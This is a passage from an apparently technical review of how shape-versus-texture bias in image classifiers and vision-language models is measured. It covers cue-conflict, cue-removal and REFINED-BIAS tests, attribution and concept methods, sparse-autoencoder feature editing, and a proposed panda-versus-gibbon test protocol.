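*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) extended the cue-conflict test to vision-language models. These models connect an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, to a language model that can answer questions about the picture. The researchers showed the models the cue-conflict images and asked which of the 16 categories best described each one.

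| System | Shape-bias score |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 22% |
| CLIP, an image encoder trained on pictures with captions | about 60% |
| Vision-language models from 2023 and 2024 | 52.9% to 73.8% |
| People | 96% |

Many of the models used CLIP as their encoder, so much of their preference for shape could have come from CLIP. But the language part made some difference. One version of LLaVA scored 4.2 points higher than its encoder alone, while Emu2-Chat scored 9.5 points lower than its encoder.

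The wording of the question mattered more. By changing only the prompt, Gavrikov and colleagues moved the score of one model, InternVL-Chat, from 49% to 72% without much effect on its accuracy. Whether this model ranked shape above texture therefore depended on the task it was given, much as children in the naming experiments paid more or less attention to shape depending on the story.

At the time, the only models that matched people were classifiers built from image generators. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) likewise found that generative models lean much more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks. It also found that the choice between shape and texture varied strongly between objects, which a single average hides. Researchers also calculate averages differently, so small differences between papers mean little. *Adopting a human developmental visual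 diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, for example, usually reports the median of the categories' scores rather than one score for all the pictures together.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that image classifiers trained in the standard way still favoured texture, and that guidance from a language model during training moved them towards shape.

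### Other conflicts in current multimodal models

Recent multimodal models can recognize shape or texture fairly well by itself. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested them on matching pictures that had the same shape or the same texture but differed in other ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched shapes correctly 72% to 98% of the time and textures 82% to 98%, depending on what differed. The tests didn't put shape and texture in conflict, so they don't show which one the models would rely on more.

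The newest conflict tests come from Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026). *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* made seven kinds of conflict between cues and tested open models from the Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma-4 families, along with more than 54,000 people. Two of the seven conflicts are related to shape against texture, but none uses that exact pair.

The first conflict combined the coarse pattern of light and dark from one picture with the fine detail of another. The second split each picture mathematically into waves, whose amplitudes record how much detail of each size the picture contains and whose phases record where that detail falls. It then combined the amplitudes of one picture with the phases of another. A third conflict, included for comparison, printed the name of one object across a picture of another.

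| Choice | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse pattern over fine detail | 79.5% | 44.1% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| Phase over amplitude | 97.4% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Object over printed word | 67.5% | 93.4% | 56.7% | 88.0% |

The second row shows that these models, like people, depend on where things are in the picture and not just on how much fine or coarse detail it contains. But that doesn't mean they prefer shape, because phase also determines the pattern within a patch of fur. The first row does show a difference from people, although fine detail includes crisp outlines as well as texture.

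Prompts changed some of these preferences much more than others. When asked to go by the printed word, Qwen3.5-9B did so 98.5% of the time, up from 12.0%. When asked to go by the coarse pattern, it did so 63.1% of the time, up from 55.8%. The researchers trained probes on the information the encoder passes to the language model and found that several cues that resisted prompting were hard to decode there, and a language model can't prioritize a cue that barely reaches it. When Gavrikov and colleagues added a few trained inputs to the encoder itself, they could steer the choice between coarse and fine detail 87% to 99% of the time.

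### What is wrong with the cue-conflict images

Burgert and colleagues, whose paper's title contradicts that of the 2018 study, make three criticisms of its method. Style transfer copies colour and pieces of local shape along with texture, so the pictures don't isolate texture. The texture covers the background as well as the object. And people answered by clicking icons that were small silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

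Texture in the background can change whether a network classifies a picture by shape or by texture. Suppose a network adds up evidence from 49 positions in a picture. The object's outline passes through ten of them and contributes 3 at each, for a total of 30. Texture contributes 1 at each position where it appears. If it appears only on the object, which covers 20 positions, shape wins by 30 to 20. If it fills the whole picture, texture wins by 49 to 30, even though the network still gives shape three times the weight of texture.

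*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) masked the texture in the background of the test pictures. This raised the shape-bias scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylized pictures would have. Since the networks hadn't changed, a large part of their original preference for texture came from how much texture the pictures contained.

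Kim and colleagues add that one cue is often clearer than the other. Some pictures contain a keyboard or a bear that nobody can find under the texture. When asked to name both the shape and the texture in each picture, people got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. If people had no preference and named whichever cue they could recognize, roughly 78/(78 + 42), or 65%, of their answers would follow shape. Their actual score of 95.9% is far higher, so they probably do prefer shape, but part of the gap between them and the networks comes from textures that people couldn't identify.

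Cue-conflict images don't fully separate shape from texture. If their shape cue were a good measure of shape, networks should find the same categories easy in these images as in silhouettes and line drawings. Kim and colleagues found a match with line drawings but not with silhouettes, so the shape cue mostly tests local contours. Success with the texture cue was also related to success with pure shapes, because bits of outline survive in the texture.

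Another complaint is that the score is only a ratio, so a network that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. The score can even rise when a network gets worse at both. When Kim and colleagues gradually reduced the precision of networks' weights from 32 bits to 2, the networks became less accurate, but their cue-conflict scores indicated a growing preference for shape.

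Finally, the usual scoring considers only a short list of categories. If a network's best guess is "rabbit", which isn't on the list, and its next is "cat", which is, its answer counts as "cat". With all 1,000 categories allowed, the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested named the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. With the short list, these figures rose to 20% and 30%. ResNet-50's shape-bias score, however, changed only from 19.4% to 22.2%. The short list makes networks look much better at recognizing these pictures, but it isn't the main reason for their apparent preference for texture.

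### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph, rather than making cues conflict, and measure how accurate the network remains. To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffle the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid disrupts local shape too. To weaken texture, they use a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but is designed to keep strong edges. To remove colour, they convert the picture to greyscale.

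They used 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories, and tested 20 people as well as the networks. This time people chose from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | With less texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
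| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues found that the standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when they reduced texture and 83% when they removed global shape, but only 28% when they also disrupted local shape. They conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test may have made this look like a preference for texture.

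Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that the same ResNet-50 design kept without local shape, from 27.6% to 61.8%. Burgert and colleagues suggest that more varied training pictures and longer training encourage a network to use more kinds of feature. But MobileNetV3 and a few other newer networks still depended heavily on local shape, so better training isn't always enough to reduce that dependence. The vision transformer had nearly the same profile as the ResNet-50 with modern training, which is evidence against the idea that transformers naturally rely more on shape. CLIP's profile was the closest to that of people.

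Comparing one column with another is riskier than comparing networks within a column, because the researchers didn't weaken every cue by the same amount. By their measurements, a bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape. A network could rely equally on shape and texture and still lose far more accuracy from the shuffling. The calibration by Jiang and colleagues, described earlier, is meant to correct for this.

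Shuffling also creates false edges where unrelated pieces meet. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each piece of a 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels across. A detector that covers 33 pixels will fit entirely inside one piece at only about 2% of its possible positions, and everywhere else it will cover a seam. So part of the fall to 28% may come from these edges rather than from missing shapes, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. However, people also see the seams, and they still kept 76%.

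The removal test has the advantage of working on any kind of picture. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five datasets of medical images and five of satellite images, then compared the results with those from five datasets of ordinary photographs.

- With ordinary photographs, disrupting shape did the most damage, and removing texture or colour did little.
- With medical images, removing colour was usually the most harmful. Stained tissue and skin conditions often differ in colour. Chest X-rays, which have none, were the exception.
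- With satellite images, weakening texture caused large losses, and colour mattered too. Fields and residential areas look like patterns from above and have no typical outline.

One would expect these differences if training gives more weight to features that are diagnostic in the training data. They also mean that no single ranking of shape and texture can hold for all neural networks. Texture distinguishes some categories of satellite image, and a network that ignored it would classify them less accurately.

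### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues' alternative, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate pictures. For shape, a program finds the object, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For texture, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the edges, and rearranges them. The 6,000 pictures cover 20 categories, ten with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries and cheetahs. People recognized 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

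The measure uses the network's full ordering of the 1,000 categories. If the correct label is in place r, the picture scores 1/r. Shape sensitivity is the average over all shape pictures:

(1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

If a network ranks the correct label first, second and hundredth for three pictures, its shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Texture sensitivity is calculated the same way. REFINED-BIAS reports both figures, so readers can tell a network that scores 8% for shape and 2% for texture from one that scores 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues also calculate a preference by dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of the two sensitivities.

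The new measure changes some comparisons a lot. All four networks in this table are ResNet-50s:

| Training pictures | Cue-conflict shape-bias score | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 22.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary and stylized | 36.6% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Blended, recoloured and partly masked | 19.6% | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Adversarially altered | 68.8% | 0.49 | 0.50 |

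The network in the third row is the least inclined to use shape by the old score but the best at recognizing shape by the new one, which also places it above the standard network on texture. The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape-bias score but recognizes shapes slightly less well than the standard one. Its worse shape recognition is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that adversarial training more than doubled accuracy on silhouettes. The two results may differ because REFINED-BIAS uses white line drawings rather than filled outlines.

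REFINED-BIAS also gives more consistent results than cue-conflict images. On cue-conflict images, more accurate networks preferred texture more strongly when researchers varied only the training of ResNet-50, but preferred shape more strongly when they varied the network design. On REFINED-BIAS, more accurate networks preferred shape more strongly in both comparisons. When only the training varied, they were also better at using both cues. Three image encoders trained with captions showed no consistent preference on cue-conflict images, but all preferred shape on REFINED-BIAS.

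Among convolutional networks, shape sensitivity rose with how much of the picture their units can respond to (correlation 0.94), while texture sensitivity fell. A BagNet limited to a 33-pixel view scored 0.24 for shape and 0.80 for texture, as expected, since it can't see an outline.

But despite its name, REFINED-BIAS can't show whether shape or texture would prevail, because it never puts both in the same picture. It measures "preference" by comparing how well a network recognizes hourglasses from their contours with how well it recognizes strawberries from their surface. If the textures had been harder to recognize, every network would have appeared to prefer shape more. The standard ResNet-50's near-equal scores of 0.56 and 0.57 therefore don't mean that it gives the two cues equal weight. Differences between networks are more informative because every network is tested on the same pictures.

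Kim and colleagues also criticize the removal tests, arguing that Burgert and colleagues don't fully account for low-level texture and still depend on a ratio. The objection to the ratio is weaker here than it was for cue conflict, because Burgert and colleagues report each network's original accuracy beside it, so readers can tell when a network with a good ratio has poor accuracy. The objection about low-level texture is stronger, because the bilateral filter leaves a lot of texture behind.

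Their experimental criticism is that the removal test doesn't respond as it should to changes in training. They took 31 ResNet-50s trained in special ways and predicted which methods would increase the preference for shape. REFINED-BIAS matched the prediction for all five groups of methods, but the removal and cue-conflict tests didn't. The removal test showed either no change or a shift towards texture, even for networks trained to use shape. The cue-conflict test showed no clear effect of training on conflicting cues or of contrastive learning, which teaches a network to treat altered versions of a picture as the same.

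This is weaker evidence for REFINED-BIAS than it seems, because the predictions came from the researchers' own expectations, including one that adversarial training should have no effect on either preference. If that expectation is wrong, a test whose results match it is wrong too. A measure of reliance also needn't follow a measure of recognition, since a network can get better at recognizing shapes in line drawings and still depend on texture in photographs, where texture is available.

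### Which ranking each test gives

The three tests measure different things, so each supports a different kind of ranking.

| Test | What it measures | What it can rank | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | which cue decides the answer when two disagree | shape against texture, at the strengths they have in those pictures | how much either contributes to ordinary answers |
| Removing a cue | accuracy lost when one cue is weaker | networks by how much they depend on the same cue | one cue against another, unless the damage is equal |
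| REFINED-BIAS | recognition from one cue alone | networks by how well they can use each cue | which cue prevails when both are present |

In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 partly to imitate a network that had learned from an event camera, which records only changes in brightness and therefore mostly captures edges. Compared with an ordinary network, the new one chose shape more often on cue-conflict images and lost accuracy faster when the researchers shuffled pieces of the picture. It therefore seems to depend on shape more as well as preferring it. The two tests have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the result more convincing. Citing Burgert and colleagues, Kihara and colleagues treat the tests as complementary. They claim only that the network's preference shifted towards shape, not that it stopped relying on texture.

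The masked backgrounds show that the amount of texture matters, which fits a weighted sum better than a strict order, but none of the tests can fully distinguish the two. A fuller test would keep the shape fixed, increase the texture in small steps, and record when the network's answer changes. For example, it could add gibbon fur to a panda's outline one patch at a time.

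## Checking a network's feature ranking from the inside

Conflict and removal tests change the image and record the network's answer. Other methods examine how the network gets from the image to the answer. They test which pixels the answer depends on, which concepts a layer represents, and how editing a layer directly changes the answer. These methods measure importance in different senses, and several can give a convincing but false impression of what the network does.

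### Scoring pixels

An attribution method scores each pixel by how much it contributed to one answer and displays the scores as a heat map, often called a saliency map. The simplest score is the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Attackers use the same gradient to fool the network.

For the small panda model described earlier, with its score of 2S + T1 + T2 + T3, the gradient is the weights: 2, 1, 1 and 1. But the gradient is less informative when a network's predicted probability is close to 0% or 100%. If the model converts its score into a probability, an ordinary panda's score of 5 becomes 99.3%. The gradient of that probability with respect to shape is only 0.013, because the probability can hardly rise any further.

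Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline b, such as a black picture, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real picture x:

(xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here S is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. With all four features set to zero, the panda model gives a probability of 50%. Integrated Gradients divides the 49.3-point rise from there into 19.7 for shape and 9.9 for each texture feature. SHAP, another popular method, credits each feature with its estimated Shapley importance for that one answer.

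The plain gradient measures something close to a feature's weight, but only for very small changes to one picture. Integrated Gradients and SHAP measure how much each part of the input contributed to one answer. None of these methods measures which feature would determine the answer if shape and texture indicated different animals. A heat map also marks places rather than properties, so it can't separate the outline of a panda's ear from the fur at its edge.

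In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests.

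Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights were random.

With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several more blocks of layers were randomized too. The outline remained because the method multiplies the gradients by the picture itself. Adebayo and colleagues also found that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced images strikingly similar to some of the maps.

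When a saliency map traces a panda's outline, the outline may come from the photograph and the method used to make the map. The map can therefore seriously mislead anyone asking whether the network relies on shape.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the random-weights test depends on the task. Its pictures contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures and gave a visibly different map for a random network. So a method that fails the test on ordinary photographs, where nobody knows what the correct map looks like, may still be useful where the right answer is known.

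### Why a credit score can mislead

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a more general limit. Its theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients both do. Completeness means the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this picture and its average output for the baseline. Linearity means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

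Completeness can require the same score for a feature in two models that respond to it differently. Let the only feature be t, the amount of fur texture, from 0 to 1, with a baseline of t = 0. One model always outputs 0. Another model's output rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to 4 at t = 0.5, then falls linearly back to 0 at t = 1. For a picture with t = 1, completeness requires a score of 0 in both models, because each model's output equals its baseline output. But lowering t to 0.9 would raise the second model's output to 0.8 and leave the first model's unchanged.

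The theorem extends this to any two ways a model might behave near a given picture. As long as the possible models include simple piecewise-linear functions, as ReLU networks do, some pair of them will behave in those two ways and still get the same score. A test based only on the score then satisfies

true-positive rate + true-negative rate ≤ 1

in the worst case, and tossing a coin also achieves 1. So a score of zero doesn't establish that the model ignores a feature, and a positive score doesn't establish that more of the feature would raise the output.

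To test whether trained networks avoid the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets, changed one feature at a time and compared the effect with the feature's scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing. Plain gradients could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method they tried was about as good as guessing. Each image "feature" was a single pixel, so the image results give little evidence about larger regions such as a whole ear.

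Their alternative is to ask a precise question and run the model many times to answer it. The conflict and removal tests do this for pandas by changing the fur and checking how the model's output changes.

### Scoring a concept

Pixel scores can't separate fur from outline, but a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) lets a researcher ask about fur specifically. Brown and Kvinge describe the method in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*. The researcher collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and others that don't, and records the activations they produce in one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the activations of the striped pictures.

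The sensitivity of class k to the concept, for picture x, is

S = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's activity and hₖ converts that activity into the score for class k. If the gradient is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. A positive value means that moving the activity slightly towards "striped" raises the class score. The researcher averages S over pictures that the network assigns to the class, then compares the average with results for random pictures.

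This measures the effect of adding a little more of a concept, so it is closer to a weight than to a measure of how much the network relies on that concept. For example, a network could be very sensitive to extra stripes and still recognize a zebra that has none.

The vector also depends on the example pictures. Comparing close-ups of panda fur with random photographs would give a vector that mixes texture with black and white colouring. Comparing them with close-ups of gibbon fur in matched colours would give one more specific to texture.

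Brown and Kvinge exploited this dependence. They left the network unchanged and altered each pixel value in the example pictures by at most 8/255. In one attack, they altered pictures of corgis until the network's activity resembled its average activity for honeycomb textures. The vector labeled "corgi" then pointed towards honeycomb, and in GoogLeNet the score suggested that corgis were important for recognizing honeycombs. Other attacks made scales look much less important for recognizing snakes. Perturbations designed on GoogLeNet also hid the importance of stripes for recognizing zebras in two other networks.

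Someone studying their own network is unlikely to face such an attack. But Brown and Kvinge found that ordinary random noise in the example pictures changed the scores too, so a panda-fur score from a single set of examples isn't very reliable.

### Scoring groups of features

Scores for single pixels or concepts can miss features that matter only together. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, developed agglomerative contextual decomposition to find such groups. It splits the activity of every layer into a part β, from a chosen group of pixels, and a part γ, from everything else. At a ReLU unit the rule is

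β′ = ReLU(β)  and  γ′ = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

If a panda's ear contributes 3 to a unit and the rest of the picture contributes −1, the unit outputs 2, and the rule assigns 3 to the ear and −1 to the rest. At the end of the network, β is the group's contribution to the class score.

The method first scores small pieces of the picture separately. It then repeatedly takes the highest-priority groups and tries adding a neighbouring piece to each, giving priority to the additions that raise a group's score most. The result is a tree with small pieces at the bottom and the whole picture at the top. This tree is a hierarchy of regions in one picture, not a ranking of features across many pictures.

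VGG-16 labelled a hockey photograph "puck", but it distinguished "puck" from its other leading answers only after the patch around the puck merged with the patch around a player's skates. The network had apparently learned that skates are good evidence for pucks, much as anglers' fingers were for tench in the photographs of that fish.

Singh and colleagues also tested the method with eleven graduate students, who had to pick the more accurate of two networks from their explanations. On ImageNet, it was the only method that helped them do better than chance, but its lead over the others wasn't statistically significant. The students also ranked it highest for making them trust a network, but that doesn't show its explanations were correct.

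In the test most relevant to the panda, Singh and colleagues ranked the pixels of handwritten digits by when they joined the tree, before and after an attack. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.59 for the fast gradient sign method, the attack that produced the gibbon. A version of the tree-building method that scored groups of pixels by blanking them out gave only 0.13. The researchers took the stability of their own trees as evidence that the trees capture fundamental features and ignore spurious noise.

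But the attack changed the network's answer, so something in the network's calculation changed a great deal, and an explanation that stays much the same may be missing that change. Adebayo and colleagues rejected Guided Backpropagation for being too stable when the network changed, and a similar worry applies here. A region's score also can't separate shape from texture, since a patch that covers an ear contains both.

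### Probing attacked pictures

The fourth premise of the panda argument is that the perturbation leaves the panda's shape intact. Probes can test whether this holds inside the network. A probe shows only whether a feature can be decoded from a layer's activations, but if it detects "round-bodied" before the attack and not after, the attack has at least changed how that layer represents the animal.

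In one exploratory experiment, researchers trained fruit and vegetable classifiers on top of CLIP's image encoder, along with probes for simple concepts such as "yellow", "sphere" and "ovaloid" at each layer. They then attacked a photograph of a lemon, and within a few steps the classifier classified it as a tomato. In the last layer, the probe for the lemon's oval form gradually stopped responding and the probe for a sphere, the shape of a tomato, started to respond. The sphere probe's response didn't change in the first and middle layers. When they attacked a lemon towards "banana", the response for "yellow" stayed the same throughout, as one would expect if the attack changes only what separates the two fruits.

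For this lemon, the fourth premise was true of the early layers and false of the last one. That fits the earlier finding that attacks disturb late layers more than early ones. But the evidence is limited to a handful of pictures, and the researchers weren't sure that their probes measured the intended concepts. In the last layer, the "ovaloid" probe may have been detecting "lemon", since lemons are oval and most of the other items aren't. It would then stop responding just because the network's answer had changed.

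In *Unveiling the Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) studied several convolutional networks and also found that attacks add concepts to the internal activity or modify those already there. For a given target class, the parts of the change that made an attack succeed were similar whatever the original picture showed. But these attacks all targeted a chosen class, unlike the attack on the panda picture, which may therefore not have added a standard set of gibbon features.

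### Deleting units

A researcher can test whether a network uses something by removing it and measuring the effect. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) describes experiments in which DeepMind researchers deleted single units and groups of units from image classifiers and recorded the loss of accuracy. The loss measures how much a classifier relied on the deleted units.

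Some units respond only to one category, such as cats, while others respond to a seemingly random mixture, such as a burger, a giraffe and a house. Morcos and Barrett report little relationship between how selective a unit is and how much deleting it harms the network's performance. A researcher who finds a clear "panda outline" unit in GoogLeNet therefore has no reason yet to think that it matters more than neighbours that are harder to interpret.

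They also found that networks that classify new pictures well withstand more deletions than networks that have merely memorized their training pictures. Deleting a single unit is therefore less informative in the networks people care about. If several units carry similar information, removing any one of them barely reduces accuracy, just as removing shape from the small panda model did not reduce its accuracy while the texture features remained.

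### Editing features with sparse autoencoders

Units are also awkward things to delete because superposition can spread one feature over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the underlying features. It rewrites a layer's activity x as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + Σ zₖ dₖ

Researchers treat each direction dₖ as a feature, and zₖ is how active that feature is. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalizes the total of the zₖ, so most of them are zero for any given patch.

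Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the autoencoder to edit one feature at a time. They record the error the autoencoder makes, change one zₖ to a new value zₖ′, rebuild the activity and add the error back. The error cancels out, so the whole procedure amounts to

x′ = x + (zₖ′ − zₖ) dₖ

and the rest of the network then runs on x′. In their best example, they reduced a "blue feathers" feature in a photograph of a blue jay. The classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In another, suppressing a "sand" feature made a network relabel a beach as earth and water without much effect on the rest of the scene. The examples are striking, but there are few of them, and the researchers found the features by browsing.

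Sharma (2026) got a much weaker result in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. Sharma chose eight recognizable features in an aircraft classifier, such as landing gear and cabin windows, and compared the effects of deleting each feature with those of blurring the part of the picture where it was most active.

| Change | Average fall in correct class's score | Answers changed |
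|---|---|---|
| Blur the region around the feature | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region of the same kind | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Delete the feature everywhere | 0.10 | 0% |
| Delete a random feature everywhere | 0.00 | 0% |

The features corresponded to parts of the picture that mattered, but no single feature decided an answer. Blurring the landing gear removes everything the network could learn from that region, while deleting one feature leaves the others in place. The test covered eight features in one network, so it doesn't contradict the blue jay example, but it suggests that the example isn't typical.

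Deleting features in groups can have a far larger effect than deleting them one at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a study of language models, reports that deleting nine selected features lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Deleting nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The same may not hold for image networks that classify pandas, but deleting groups of features and comparing the results with matched controls is a better test than deleting single features.

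Before deleting a "fur" feature, a researcher has to know that it represents fur. The usual evidence is the set of pictures in which the feature is most active, but this can mislead in two ways. A feature may be active in one part of a picture because of something in another part. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found a feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth but also needed eyes and a nose. Two features can also be active on the same patches but represent different properties, such as the texture and colour of panda fur.

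Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tackle the second problem by turning a feature up or down and using a decoder to redraw the picture from the edited activity. If the stripes become denser and the colour stays the same, the feature probably represents stripe density. To test these explanations of what a feature represents, they had a language model predict which of two new photographs would activate the feature more. For the vision model DINOv3, adding the redrawn pictures to examples of high and low activity raised accuracy from 73.0% to 74.8% on one set of bird photographs, but lowered it slightly on ImageNet, from 76.9% to 76.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so many features were still hard to identify.

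Many features also have little effect when edited. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that only 10% to 15% of the features in CLIP's deeper layers were steerable.

Finally, a feature may be an artifact of the autoencoder rather than part of the network. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points. Li deleted a feature found by one, separately deleted the closest match found by another, and compared the effects on the vision model's output. The effects were nearly the same for 12% to 70% of matched pairs, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the autoencoder. In a control with random directions, no pair had nearly the same effects. This suggests that many features do reappear across autoencoders, but that a single autoencoder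 doesn't give a reliable list of the network's features.

The autoencoder's inventory of features may also be biased. Training rewards an autoencoder for reproducing a layer's activity, regardless of how that activity affects the network's answer. If a simple feature such as colour accounts for much more of the activity than the animal's outline does, the autoencoder will capture colour in detail and the outline badly, even if the outline determines more of the answers.

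### A test for the panda and the gibbon

The following protocol combines several of these methods because none of them alone can establish that shape outranks texture. It is for one trained network, such as GoogLeNet.

The claim that shape outranks texture is too vague to be proved wrong. A testable version would be that, for photographs of pandas and gibbons like those in ImageNet, this network relies more on the arrangement of the body's contours than on fur texture, and follows the contours when the two conflict at equal strength. Before seeing the results, the researcher should also decide whether "shape" means global shape, local shape or both, whether the claim is about all the texture features together or any one of them, and how large a difference will count.

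The basic set of matched pictures combines each animal's shape with each animal's fur, giving four kinds. The poses should vary in the same way for both animals, and the background should be plain. The fur should keep its fine pattern, but its colours and brightness should be the same for both animals. Otherwise the panda's black and white patches could determine the network's answer. A panda repainted with another panda's fur is a control for the editing. If the network fails to recognise it as a panda, the pictures aren't fit for the test. People should also try to name each cue alone, because *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* found that many textures in the standard conflict pictures were hard to identify.

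The best measurement is the margin, the network's score for "panda" minus its score for "gibbon", before softmax. It can reveal changes too small to alter the answer. Suppose the average margins are:

| | Panda fur | Gibbon fur |
|---|---|---|
| Panda shape | 7 | 2 |
| Gibbon shape | −1 | −6 |

If changing the shape moved the margin by 8 with either kind of fur, and changing the fur moved it by 5 with either shape, that would suggest the network ranks shape above fur. The reverse result would count against that ranking. If the effect of shape depended strongly on the fur, the network would be using the two in combination, and a simple ranking would describe it poorly.

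This test removes one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. One version of each photograph keeps the outline and large colour patches but smooths away the fur. Another keeps pieces of fur but destroys the arrangement of the body. As with the tests by Burgert and colleagues, the comparison is fair only if both edits remove a similar share of the available information, so the test needs a separate estimate of how much each edit removes. If the margin falls more when the fur is removed than when the body is rearranged, that would count against the claim that shape outranks texture. If accuracy doesn't fall in either case, each cue may be enough on its own.

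To increase the conflict gradually, the researcher starts with an ordinary panda, replaces its fur with gibbon fur one patch at a time, and notes when the answer changes. If the answer becomes "gibbon" while the two cues are still equally strong, by the standard chosen at the start, that is evidence against a larger weight on shape. If it changes only when gibbon fur covers nearly the whole body, the result rules out a strict order but is compatible with a larger weight on shape. The researcher also runs the reverse series, with panda fur on a gibbon, to check that the network doesn't just favour one label.

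The four kinds of picture can also help a researcher find features inside the network to intervene on. Shape features should respond to the body whatever its fur, and fur features should respond to the fur whatever the body. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) uses a similar method, with pairs of pictures that share only a shape or only a texture. The researcher should choose the features on half the pictures and test them on the other half, using several autoencoders trained from different starting points.

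The main test is to delete the whole shape group, then the whole fur group, and compare the effect of each deletion with that of deleting random groups of the same size and activity. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) defines a ratio that can serve as a further check, ablation specificity, which is the fall in the targeted feature divided by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means the deletion affected the targeted feature about as much as it affected the others on average.

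If deleting the fur group lowered the margin more than deleting the shape group, that would count against shape. The evidence against shape would be clearest if a probe could read the shape group perfectly, but deleting that group had no more effect than a random deletion, while deleting the fur group changed many answers. If neither deletion has more effect than its controls, the researcher has probably failed to find the features that matter. The researcher can also run a second conflict test, without visibly editing the image, by copying the shape features' activity from a gibbon image into the network's run on a panda image. If the answer stays "panda" after a complete swap of the shape features, but changes after the same swap of the fur features, that also counts against shape.

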